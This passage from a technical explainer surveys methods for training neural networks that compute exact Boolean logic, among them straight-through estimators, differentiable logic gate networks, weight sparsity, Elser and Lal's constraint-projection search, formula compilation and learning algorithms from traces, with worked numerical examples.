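A better test keeps the data fixed and changes only how the network learns. If the network becomes more robust without losing accuracy, the data didn't force it to be fragile. Min and Vidal ran this test on real images in 2024. When telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, networks with a higher p were harder to fool and slightly more accurate. The same held for photographs of objects that a pretrained network had first converted into features. However, the hidden units did not learn the individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain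 the improvement. By contrast, the loss of accuracy in the second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that some fragile patterns in images carry information that the robust ones lack.

Both causes may operate in the same network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues doesn't cover the bugs.

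A decisive experiment for discrete rules would train networks on a fully known rule, with inputs scattered at random around the corners of the cube so that the data contain no fragile patterns. It would then test whether small perturbations fool networks that are wrong on a few corners more easily than networks that are right on all of them. None of these studies includes such an experiment. The experiments on synthetic clusters come closest, because the best rule is known to be assigning each input to the nearest center, and networks that classify almost every ordinary input correctly still deviate from that rule.

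## Can a network be trained with soft values and then made discrete?

Researchers can train a network with values between 0 and 1 and then replace them with bits, often losing little or no accuracy. The resulting network computes a Boolean function exactly, but it may not be the right function. Some methods round during training and others only at the end. One method builds the network from functions whose answers rounding can't change. Setting most weights to zero also simplifies a network, but it doesn't make the remaining weights discrete.

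### The straight-through estimator

Since rounding has no useful slope, the straight-through estimator rounds when the network computes its output and ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient. For a weight w and a loss L:

- forward: r = 1 if w > 1/2, otherwise r = 0
- backward: use ∂L/∂r in place of ∂L/∂w

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes this method and credits it to a 2012 lecture by Hinton.

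Suppose a unit outputs r, the right output is 1, and the loss is (r − 1)². If w starts at 0.3, then r is 0 and the slope with respect to r is −2. The true slope with respect to w is zero, but the estimator uses −2, so steps of size 0.05 move w to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The output stays at 0 until the third step, when it jumps to 1. The loss is then zero and w stops changing, whereas a sigmoid unit with cross-entropy loss would keep drifting. But if the best output were 0.4, w would rise whenever r is 0 and fall whenever r is 1, so it would keep crossing the threshold forever.

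The substitute slope is biased. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has the right sign for a single layer, but not necessarily when it passes back through several hidden layers. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reports that test accuracy stayed below about 93% with the plain straight-through estimator in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98% with a different estimator there and straight-through only in the output layer.

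The name "straight-through estimator" is used for more than one method. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the plain version from an estimator derived for units that output 1 with some probability. The plain version is one of a larger family of methods called surrogate gradients, which replace the slope of the step function with the slope of a smoother function. Zeng and colleagues, for example, used a sigmoid.

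### One gate with several candidates

A logic gate network has no weights on its connections. Each gate takes two inputs, usually over random connections that never change, and training only determines which of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs the gate computes. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) make this choice smooth by letting every gate compute a weighted average of all sixteen functions. Training adjusts a number zᵢ for each function, and softmax turns these numbers into the weights of the average.

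The functions also need soft forms that accept values between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, the probability that two independent events with probabilities a and b both happen. OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. Here is a gate with only these three candidates and the inputs a = 0.9 and b = 0.2:

| Candidate | Soft form | Output | zᵢ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 0.18 | 0 | 0.042 |
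| OR | a + b − ab | 0.92 | 3 | 0.844 |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 | 1 | 0.114 |

The weighted average is 0.87. After training, the gate keeps only its most likely function, OR. Its inputs become the bits 1 and 0, so it outputs 1.

*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) splits this change into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing the mixture with one function, which here moves the output from 0.87 to 0.92. The computation gap comes from replacing the soft function with the real gate, which moves it from 0.92 to 1. If the inputs are already bits, the soft function and the real gate agree, so only the selection gap remains.

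During training, the slope of the loss with respect to zᵢ is

(slope with respect to the gate's output) × (weight of function i) × (output of function i − output of the mixture)

If the gate's output should be higher, functions that output more than the mixture gain weight, and the others lose it. The functions share a fixed total weight, which tends to concentrate on one of them.

### When the most likely gate is wrong

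A mixture can give all the right answers while its most likely function gives a wrong one. Suppose the rule is AND, and the gate has put a weight of 0.40 on the function A, which copies the first input, 0.35 on B, which copies the second, and 0.25 on AND:

| Inputs | A (0.40) | B (0.35) | AND (0.25) | Mixture | Rounded mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
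| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rounded mixture is correct on all four pairs, but conversion keeps A, which outputs 1 instead of 0 for the pair (1,0). More training would fix this gate, because AND alone has a lower loss than the mixture.

More training doesn't always help, however. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. In one instance, a network adds up the outputs of 100 gates, and the right total is always 1. Every gate gives a weight of 0.99 to the function that always outputs 0 and 0.01 to the one that always outputs 1. The total is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the loss is zero and training can't reduce it further. Conversion makes every gate output 0, so the network is wrong on every input, although a discrete network with exactly one gate set to 1 would have been right. With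 1,000 gates, each could give a weight of 0.999 to the function that always outputs 0, and the converted network would still be wrong.

Gerlach measures how much worse the converted network is than the best discrete network, and divides the difference into three gaps:

- training gap: loss of the trained soft network minus loss of the best soft network
- relaxation gap: loss of the best soft network minus loss of the best discrete network
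- discretization gap: loss of the converted network minus loss of the trained soft network

The relaxation gap is never positive, because the soft networks include every discrete one. For the AND gate, with mean squared error over the four input pairs, the training gap is 0.07, the relaxation gap is 0 and the discretization gap is 0.18. The three gaps add up to 0.25, the loss of the A gate. In the network of 100 gates, the discretization gap accounts for the whole error.

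These examples may not be typical. In the trained image classifiers that Gerlach examined, switching a typical gate to its most likely function changed its output by only about 0.002. But a gate's uncertainty was a poor predictor of the damage from converting it, with a correlation of at most 0.45 in any layer and close to zero in some.

### Accuracy after conversion

For convolutional logic gate networks, which apply the same small trees of gates all over an image, Petersen and colleagues found a substantial discretization gap early in training and a very small one late. The network first learns a smooth function with undecided gates, and the gates then settle. These are the accuracies of the converted networks on CIFAR-10, along with the best earlier network with random connections:

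| Network | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
| Convolutional, smallest | 60.38% | 0.40 million |
| Convolutional | 71.01% | 3.08 million |
| Convolutional | 80.17% | 16.0 million |
| Convolutional | 84.99% | 28.9 million |
| Convolutional, largest | 86.29% | 61.0 million |

XNOR-Net, a network with binary weights, needs about 1.78 billion gates to reach nearly the same accuracy as the largest of these. On MNIST, a convolutional logic network with 1.27 million gates reached 99.35% accuracy.

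The starting weights matter a great deal. For any pair of inputs, half of the sixteen functions output 1, so a gate that weights them equally outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are. Random starting weights come close to this, and after several layers the outputs carry little information about the input. Petersen and colleagues therefore start each gate with about 90% of its weight on the function that copies its first input. Without this, the accuracy of the 28.9-million-gate network fell from 84.99% to 76.18%.

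The gap is more persistent in deep networks with random connections. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 12 layers of 256,000 gates on CIFAR-10 for 48 hours, and 49.81% of the gates were still about as far from settling on one logic function as untrained gates. In *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Rüttgers et al. (2026) attribute the difficulty of training deep networks to the way each gate's logic function is encoded. They reduce the sixteen numbers per gate to four, one for each row of a two-input truth table, and report that training then converges in 8.5 times fewer steps.

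### Does random noise close the gap?

Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by 98% by having each gate pick one function at random in every forward pass. The gate adds Gumbel noise to each zᵢ and uses the function with the highest total. Gumbel noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The probability of picking each function then equals its softmax weight, so the gate in the first example would use OR about 84% of the time. The gradient comes from the soft mixture, as in the straight-through estimator. Training was 4.5 times faster, and no gates stayed undecided.

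Their explanation is that noise steers training toward flat regions of the loss, where replacing the mixture with one function raises the loss only slightly. They show that averaging over the noise adds approximately π²/(12τ²) times the total curvature to the loss, where τ is the softmax temperature. The temperature needs tuning, since final accuracy was 57.5% at τ = 1 but 48.0% at τ = 2 and 54.6% at τ = 0.01.

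Kim disputes this explanation and tested noise separately from the choice of a single function. The table gives the largest selection gap during training on black-and-white MNIST images, in percentage points, for six-layer networks at τ = 2:

| Forward pass | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 24 | 40 |
| One function | 0 | 1 |

In this test, training the network with one function per gate, as it would later run, closed the gap, while adding noise to mixtures widened it. A mixture can work even when none of its functions works alone. If the AND gate above had to use its most likely function during training, it would output 1 for the pair (1,0), and the resulting error would reduce A's weight.

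The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Yousefi and colleagues also justify their method partly by the match between training and later use, and using one function per gate narrowed the gap further in their experiments. Noise alone helped too, but they tested it with different images, deeper networks and other settings.

Another advantage of choosing one function per gate is that the temperature affects only the gradient. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses a low temperature in the forward pass, which makes choices nearly definite, and a high one in the backward pass, which lets the gradient reach many functions. Kim found that when the temperature is too low, the method with Gumbel noise can collapse from about 98% accuracy to about 50%. His method, CAGE, picks the most likely function without noise and lowers the gradient's temperature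 as each gate's probabilities concentrate on one function. It reached over 98% accuracy on MNIST and over 58% on CIFAR-10, with no selection gap.

A network with no gap can still be less accurate than one with a gap. In Gerlach's comparison on one small convolutional design, CAGE reached 63.3%, while ordinary soft training with conversion at the end reached 64.6%. The best result, 66.4%, came from switching all the gates to their most likely functions partway through training. On another design, CAGE did slightly better than conversion at the end. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have no exact rule to compare the converted networks with, so these figures don't show whether discrete gates help a network learn such a rule.

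### Functions that harden without changing their answers

Wright (2023), in *∂𝔹 Nets*, avoids the conversion problem by choosing the soft functions differently. Call a value high if it is above 1/2 and low otherwise, and let harden(x) replace high values with 1 and low ones with 0. A soft function f is hard-equivalent to a Boolean function g if

harden(f(x)) = g(harden(x))

for all inputs between 0 and 1 that aren't exactly 1/2. In words, rounding the inputs first or the output afterwards gives the same answer. If every function in a network has this property, so does the whole network, and converting it changes none of its answers.

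The product ab doesn't qualify as a soft AND, because two inputs of 0.6 are both high but their product, 0.36, is low. Chaining these gates can turn TRUE into FALSE, just as chaining the weak AND gates does. If both inputs start at 0.9 and each gate's output is used for both inputs of the next, the outputs are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43.

The minimum of a and b does qualify, but it gives a slope only to the smaller input, so the other input learns nothing. Wright adds information about both inputs without letting the result cross 1/2. With m for the minimum and s for the average of a and b, his soft AND is

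- 1/2 + s(m − 1/2) if m is above 1/2
- m + s(1/2 − m) otherwise

For the inputs 0.6 and 0.9, m is 0.6 and s is 0.75, so the output is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.575, which is still high. Wright calls this margin packing. In a chain of these gates, TRUE never turns into FALSE in exact arithmetic, but the distance from 1/2 falls by nearly half at each gate. Starting from 0.6, the distance becomes too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers after a little over twenty gates. The converted network doesn't have this problem, because it passes on only bits.

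The output layer rounds even during training, with a straight-through estimator for the gradient. Otherwise training might raise an output from 0.51 to 0.6, which doesn't change the answer and could make the answer to another example wrong. The earlier layers don't use the estimator, so its errors don't build up.

Wright tested these networks on three small problems:

| Task | Hardening network | Size of its weights | Ordinary neural network |
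|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 93.9% | 236 bytes | 93.8% |
| XOR with noise | 97.9% | 288 bytes | 95.4% |
| MNIST | 94.0% | 13,230 bytes | 98.6% |

The MNIST network was too small to fit its training data, because a larger one exceeded the available memory.

The XOR task is the most relevant because it has an exact rule. The answer depends on two of twelve bits, and 40% of the training labels are wrong. In 100 runs, test accuracy ranged from 93.6% to 100%. The conversion loses no accuracy by construction, so runs below 100% ended with a Boolean function that isn't XOR. A Tsetlin machine, which learns logical formulas without gradient descent, averaged 99.3%.

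A discrete network is easier to check than a soft one, because standard logic software can simplify it or search for inputs with a given property. But it can still be hard to read. For example, a toy network that chose between a T-shirt and a coat from five yes-or-no facts about the weather became two weighted sums, each compared with 11.

### Setting most weights to zero

Sparsity limits how many weights a network uses. The L0 norm measures sparsity directly by counting the nonzero weights, but it has no slope, because shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count unchanged. The L1 penalty is a common substitute. It pulls every weight toward zero with the same force λ, however small the weight is. Suppose the loss pulls a positive weight away from zero with a force of 0.02. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.05 takes that weight to zero. An L2 penalty with the same λ pulls with a force of 0.1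 × w, which balances the loss at w = 0.2, so the weight stays nonzero.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI directly control L0, the number of nonzero weights. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

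To measure the benefit, they took twenty simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on that task below a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict code equally well. One circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In it, one unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

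For a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights makes predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and is easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues could not yet scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also begun training sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, with preliminary results.

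### Is a sparse network exact?

Sparsity can make a circuit small and readable without making its rule correct. Another circuit that Gao and colleagues examined decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. With made-up numbers, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Among 20 tokens, two brackets average only 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the circuit mistakes a nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed that the full model makes the mistake on longer lists, as do dense models of similar capability.

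Sparsity also doesn't limit how much information each remaining weight can hold. Written in binary, the weight 0.6875 is 0.1011, and the four digits after the point can serve as the truth table of a two-input function. A network that can double a number and split off its whole part could read these digits one at a time. A 32-bit weight has enough digits to store the truth table of any of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. Such a weight adds one to the L0 count, the same as a weight of exactly 1.

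The positions of the nonzero weights also contain information. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording which ones takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, while storing the value of each can take up to 32 bits. So the digits of the weights may make up most of a sparse network's description, and MDL training penalizes them while the L0 penalty does not. Elser and Lal's networks are sparse because of a margin requirement instead, and their weights are also discrete.

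*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers could each be explained simply, far more than in dense models. But an explanation that fits one kind of text may be incomplete, because a weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

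## Can training search for exact logic directly?

Training can search for exact logic directly if the rule is small and made of simple gates. Logic gate networks trained by gradient descent have to use continuous approximations of their gates during training. Elser and Lal instead search, without a loss function, for weights and signals that satisfy a list of strict conditions. Of two other methods from 2026, one learns a formula and then builds a network from it, and the other trains the probabilities with which a program samples circuits. The last three methods all produce discrete rules, though those rules can still be wrong.

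### Two constraints in place of a loss

In Elser and Lal's networks, every node outputs the sign of its weighted sum w·x, so its output y is −1 or +1. A node with m inputs, one of which is always −1 and serves as the bias, must also satisfy

|w·x| ≥ √(m/s) and w·w = m

The first condition keeps the weighted sum away from zero by a margin, and a smaller s requires a wider margin. The second fixes the size of the weights, because otherwise scaling them up could produce any margin.

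During training, each node has a separate copy of its weights, inputs and output for every example. The search adjusts all these numbers until they satisfy two constraints:

- A: in every copy, the output is −1 or +1, it has the same sign as the weighted sum, and the weighted sum respects the margin.
- B: connected nodes agree, so that each node's output equals the input that later nodes receive from it. All examples share the same weights, and each node's squared weights add up to m.

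A includes the fixed training inputs, and B includes the correct answers. Either constraint is easy to satisfy alone. To satisfy A, the program takes each copy separately and changes its weights, inputs and output as little as possible to make them consistent. To satisfy B, it averages the copies and rescales the weights. If three examples have the values 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 for the same weight, all three become 1.2 before rescaling. The smallest change that satisfies a constraint is called a projection.

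An input may temporarily be 0.9 under constraint A alone, and an output may be 0.9 under constraint B alone. When both constraints hold, every output is −1 or +1 and every input equals an output, so every input is also −1 or +1.

To satisfy both constraints at once, the program puts all the numbers into one long vector z and repeats three steps:

- z_A = the projection of z onto A
- z_B = the projection of 2z_A − z onto B
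- new z = z + β(z_B − z_A)

The step size β is usually 0.2. The gap is the distance between z_A and z_B. When it is zero, a single point satisfies both constraints and the search ends.

A small example shows why this works better than projecting back and forth. Let A consist of the points (0, 1) and (2, 0), and let B be the horizontal axis, so that (2, 0) is the only solution. From (0, 0), the nearest point of A is (0, 1), and the nearest point of B to that is (0, 0) again. Projecting back and forth is stuck there. With the rule above, z moves down by 0.2 at each step. After eight steps it reaches (0, −1.6), which is closer to (2, 0) than to (0, 1). It then moves right toward (2, −1.6), covering a fifth of the remaining distance each time, while z_A stays at the solution and z_B approaches it. The gap is 1 at first, jumps to 2 and then shrinks to zero. (The overview in Elser and Lal's paper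 prints the difference as z_A − z_B, but with that sign z would move up forever. Their detailed formula has the sign used here.)

The method generalizes an algorithm for phase retrieval, an image reconstruction problem. It isn't guaranteed to find a solution in reasonable time, and Elser and Lal don't expect a general guarantee, because even NP-complete problems can be written as two easy constraints. But once the gap is zero, z stops changing, whereas cross-entropy training can move a network away from an exact solution.

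### Why a wide margin leaves few weights

Call an input relevant if flipping it changes the node's output for at least one setting of the other inputs. Suppose n inputs are relevant, and the smallest of their weights has size v. For some setting of the other inputs, flipping this one changes the output. The contribution c of the others must then be smaller in size than v, so that c + v and c − v have opposite signs. The one nearer to zero is v − |c| away from it, so the margin is at most v. Each of the n relevant weights has size at least v, and their squares add up to at most m. Therefore nv² ≤ m, and

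margin ≤ v ≤ √(m/n)

A required margin of √(m/s) is possible only if n is at most s.

With s = 3, a node has one or three relevant inputs. It can't have two, because the input with the larger weight would always decide the output. A node with one relevant input copies or negates it. With three, the required margin is the largest possible, so the three weights must have the same size and all others must be zero. The node then computes a majority vote, which becomes AND or OR if one of the three inputs is the constant.

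In a layer that receives 32 signals and the constant, m is 33 and the required margin is 3.32. Three weights of size 3.32 just meet this requirement, but five equal weights would each have size 2.57, giving a margin of only 2.57. The unit that compares two 8-bit numbers by their place values would need s to be at least 43,691, so a small s rules it out and the network has to make the comparison with many simple gates.

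The argument assumes that every combination of the node's relevant inputs occurs during training. If two inputs always agree in the training data, the node can divide one weight between them in any proportion. Elser and Lal see this in the upper layers of their trained networks, where the weights vary more than in the first layer.

### Recovering random circuits

The main experiment tests whether the method can learn a circuit from input-output examples. Elser and Lal generated two random circuits, each with five layers of 32 gates. On average, half the gates copied a value from the layer below. The rest were ANDs and ORs in one circuit and three-input majority gates in the other, with negations placed at random. The learner saw pairs of 32-bit input and output strings and had to fill in a fully connected network of the same depth and width, using s = 3.

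With 128 examples, test accuracy stayed well below 100%. With 256 or more, it was approaching 100% on both circuits when the runs ended after a million iterations. There are about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so the training examples covered almost none of them.

Counting the possible circuits shows why so few examples can be enough. Elser and Lal estimate that singling out one function of this kind takes about 1,868 bits of information. Each example has 32 output bits, but they are partly predictable from one another, so an example supplies only 10.6 bits of information for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit. Dividing 1,868 by these figures gives about 176 and 132 examples, which fits a change somewhere between 128 and 256.

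This applies to typical circuits of this size, but not all. Five layers of two-input ANDs can compute the AND of all 32 bits, which differs from the constant FALSE on only one of the 4.3 billion possible inputs. No learner could reliably distinguish the two functions using 256 random examples.

Accuracy here is the share of output bits that are correct, so it can be high even when many outputs contain an error. If each bit is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only 72% of the 32-bit outputs are entirely right. A curve that approaches 100% is therefore strong evidence of generalization, but it doesn't prove that the solution is exact.

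### The same circuits with gradient descent

Elser and Lal also trained ReLU networks of the same depth and width with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. These networks showed no transition. On the majority circuit with 256 examples, the networks fitted the training data perfectly but got only 74% of test bits right, where guessing gives 50%. Fewer than one output in 400 was entirely correct. Smaller batches made no real difference.

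Perhaps the ReLU networks fail only because their signals or weights aren't discrete. To check, Elser and Lal trained four variants on the majority circuit. Three of them round the signals, the weights or both, using straight-through estimators, and the fourth has smooth tanh units. The table gives the percentage of correct test bits:

| Network | 128 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-valued signals, ordinary weights | 69.2 | 84.8 |
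| Ordinary signals, weights of equal size | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Two-valued signals and weights of equal size | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Smooth signals (tanh), ordinary weights | 72.7 | 78.6 |

Two-valued signals help when there is enough data, but none of the variants performs nearly as well as the constraint method. Forcing every weight to the same size makes even the training examples hard to fit. In those networks, every node depends on all its inputs, while a gate in the target circuit uses at most three. Elser and Lal also tried keeping only the three largest weights of each node after every AdamW step, but this did badly too.

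They describe their gradient runs as baselines, or starting points for improvement. They trained each of the four variants with a single random seed and standard settings, not tuned for this task. The results show that ordinary gradient training fails here, but they don't rule out that another form of it could succeed.

### Cellular automata, multiplication and autoencoders

Gradient descent did succeed on a simpler task, learning one step of a cellular automaton called rule 30. A cellular automaton updates a row of bits by applying the same small rule at every position. In rule 30, each new bit is the XOR of the old bit's left neighbor with the OR of the old bit and its right neighbor. Elser and Lal used rows of 16 bits joined into a ring. The constraint method needed about 96 examples to learn the step.

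AdamW also reached 100% test accuracy, with both 96 and 128 examples, after Elser and Lal added an L1 penalty and a penalty that held each node's weights near a fixed size. It fitted the training data first, then kept reducing the penalty for a long time before abruptly finding the rule. In another set of runs, it reached only 98.8% with 96 examples and needed 160 to get every test output right. On data from two steps of the rule, where each output depends on five input bits, it had trouble fitting even the training examples. The penalties didn't help on the random circuits either. Elser and Lal suggest that a penalty on single nodes suits rules in which each output depends on a few nearby bits, but can't be used to identify a computation spread over five layers.

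Rule 30 also shows the benefit of a readable network. Elser and Lal followed the large weights back from one output and found that it depends on exactly three inputs and that the gates in between compute rule 30. This checks that output for all 65,536 possible rows without relying on a random test.

In the multiplication experiment, the training data contained all sixteen products of two 2-bit numbers, so the experiment tested the search, not generalization. The resulting circuit had nine gates, one more than necessary. An exhaustive search over circuits of two-input ANDs and ORs, with free negations, proved that the minimum is eight. Multiplying 3-bit numbers took four layers and about 500,000 iterations. With three layers, the gap never closed, which suggests that no solution exists at that depth. Elser and Lal see no reason to think that such circuits reveal how to multiply longer numbers.

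The method easily gives the 1986 autoencoder a strictly binary code. Random patterns were harder, and Elser and Lal had to add a layer to the decoder, though they didn't know why it was needed. They then trained the decoder alone to produce 32 random patterns from the 32 possible 5-bit codes. With s = 5, all 20 attempts succeeded, but with s = 7, none did within two million iterations. Any solution for s = 5 is also valid for s = 7, so the stricter condition, s = 5, made solutions easier to find even though it allowed fewer.

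### What the method needs

Copying the network for every example takes a lot of memory. The network for the random circuits has 5,280 weights. For each example, the program stores a copy of every weight, an input for each weight, and the node outputs, or about 5.5 million numbers for 512 examples. Elser and Lal therefore also worked through the 512 examples in batches, replacing one batch with the next at regular intervals. For the same total work, performance was only slightly worse with batches of 256 or 128, but clearly worse with batches of 64. Their demonstration program runs on a single processor core, and they haven't trained anything close to a language model.

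The random circuits also suit the method unusually well, because the learner had the right depth, the right width and a value of s that allows exactly the gates in the circuit. Someone with real data wouldn't know these settings. If the network is too small, the gap stays open, which is a useful warning. If it is too large, more circuits fit the data, so the learner needs more examples. By Elser and Lal's formula, allowing ten layers instead of five would raise the number needed for the majority circuit from 132 to about 250.

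If no exact rule fits the data, the search has no solution to find. Elser and Lal trained a network to produce sixteen typical versions of the digit 4 from 1,024 MNIST images. The search never reached an exact solution, but its nearest compromise matched 81.0% of the pixels, compared with 82.6% for a standard clustering method.

### Learning a formula and compiling it

Another way to get an exact network is to learn a formula without any network and then translate it. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, do this in rounds:

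- Look for pairs of training inputs that differ in a single bit, and count how often the answers differ too. Keep the K bits that matter most by this measure.
- Group the training examples by the values of those K bits, and give each group its most common answer.
- Use Espresso, an established program for simplifying logic, to find a short formula for the resulting table. The formula is an OR of ANDs.
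- Treat the examples the formula gets wrong as a new rule to learn, and combine the next formula with the earlier ones by XOR.

The translation into ReLU units is exact for inputs of 0 and 1. If c of a gate's r inputs are 1, AND is ReLU(c − r + 1) and OR is ReLU(c) − ReLU(c − 1). For three inputs, XOR is

c − 2·ReLU(c − 1) + 2·ReLU(c − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as c goes from 0 to 3. The finished network has five layers after the input, and a reader can tell which units compute which gate.

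Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested the method on random rules that depend on only some of the input bits. They compared the compiled network with an ordinary ReLU network trained by Adam and with Espresso applied directly to all the input bits. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of their eleven settings:

| Input bits | Relevant bits | K | Training examples | Compiled network | Trained network | Espresso alone |
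|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 84.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1 | 62.5 | 65.1 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3 | 72.7 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6 | 57.7 | 57.1 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8 | 100.0 | did not finish |

The trained network was more accurate in seven of the eleven settings and the compiled one in four. The compiled network did best when K equaled the number of relevant bits, which a user would rarely know. It fell furthest behind the other two methods with 23 input bits, probably because 4,000 random inputs of that length contain, for each bit, only about one pair that differs in that bit alone. Espresso on its own recovered the rule with 23 bits but took almost ten minutes instead of about a second. With 20 bits and all possible inputs,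 it didn't finish in three hours.

In the last row, the training data contained every possible input, and the compiled network still got about 8% of them wrong. Each gate computes its own operation exactly, but together the gates form the wrong formula. The ordinary network, which has no readable gates, made almost no errors after a single pass through the same data.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios also note that the exact match between formula and network doesn't show that the formula is right on unseen inputs. They prove a separate bound on the average error there, and this bound shrinks like 1/√T with T training examples. The proof assumes that the program identifies the right bits in every round, that each correction depends on only a few of them, and that each round uses fresh examples. The program they tested reuses the same examples in every round.

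### Training a distribution over circuits

*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) returns to gradient descent but uses it to train probabilities. Each gate in its stochastic Boolean circuit samples two inputs from the layer below and one of the sixteen two-input functions. Training adjusts the probabilities of both choices, so it can change the wiring as well as the functions.

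One theorem shows that every draw is a valid Boolean circuit, whatever the probabilities. Another shows that for any Boolean function, some setting of a large enough model draws a correct circuit with a probability as close to 1 as desired. For rules that depend on very few of the input bits, the number of gates can grow almost in proportion to the length of the input. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the right probabilities. The right choices also have to be nearly certain. If a circuit depends on 100 separate choices and each is right 99.9% of the time, the whole circuit is right about 90% of the time.

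The experiments used the full truth table of each rule for training, so there were no unseen inputs. The stochastic circuits reproduced the entire table for 97.1% of the rules, compared with 98.7% to 99.9% for ordinary ReLU networks of various sizes.

Li and colleagues then counted how many hidden units take at most two different values over all possible inputs. All units in their circuits do, but only about 20% of those in the ReLU networks do. They take this as a reason to doubt that ordinary networks reason. But this count is a poor measure of whether a network's answers are right. It includes units that always output 0, and the networks that add by rotating angles can get every sum right with hardly any such two-valued units.

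## Can a network learn a whole algorithm exactly from worked traces?

Gradient descent can learn a whole algorithm if the training examples show every step of the work. The strongest evidence comes from small networks that read and write symbols on a grid. After training on sums of at most three digits, these networks added 5,000-digit numbers without a mistake. Researchers have also extracted discrete machines from such networks and proved that the machines are correct for inputs of every length. But someone must already have the algorithm to produce the examples.

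### What answers alone can't settle

Many arithmetic experiments train a network only on problems and their answers. In 1967, E. M. Gold proved that no learning algorithm can identify every computable function from such data, even if it can choose the inputs. In his setting, a learner receives an endless sequence of input-output pairs from an unknown function and proposes a program after each pair. It identifies the function if it eventually settles on a correct program.

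The proof constructs a function that defeats a given learner. The function outputs 0 on every input until the learner produces a program that outputs 0 on some input it hasn't seen yet. The learner must eventually do this, because a function that is 0 from some point on is computable, so the learner must be able to find it. The function then outputs 1 on that unseen input and goes back to outputting 0. Repeating this forever gives a computable function on which the learner is wrong infinitely often.

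Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, show that a learner can eventually identify any computable function from input-output pairs if it also gets approximate running times. With pairs alone, a candidate program that hasn't answered yet may be wrong or merely slow, and no general method can tell which. A running time lets the learner reject a candidate that takes too long. Traces are also enough, because a trace records every step of a computation and therefore gives its running time.

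Gold's result doesn't rule out learning addition, or any other particular function, from pairs. Papazov and Flammarion prove that some programs, even fast ones, are hard to learn from traces, because the amount of trace data needed grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the program.

### A controller on a grid

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained networks on traces of this kind. The problem is written on a grid that can grow without limit, with one symbol per cell. At each step, a controller reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighboring cell or stops. The expert is a hand-written program that works the same way and has a few internal states. A trace records what the expert read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

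Their main controller is called a differentiable finite-state transducer (DFST). Its memory is a vector h, and each symbol x has its own three matrices. When the controller reads x, it calculates

- new memory: A[x]h
- scores for what to write: B[x]h
- scores for where to move: C[x]h

and carries out the write and the move with the highest scores. There is no activation function. An exact solution exists, because h can have a 1 in the position of the expert's current state and 0 elsewhere, and A[x] can shift that 1 to the position of the next state. Training doesn't start there. It starts with every A[x] leaving h unchanged and with B and C at zero, and gradient descent reduces the squared difference between the scores and the expert's choices.

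The controller always writes a whole symbol, such as 1 rather than 0.97, so errors can't build up on the grid as they do in the chain of AND gates. They can still build up in h.

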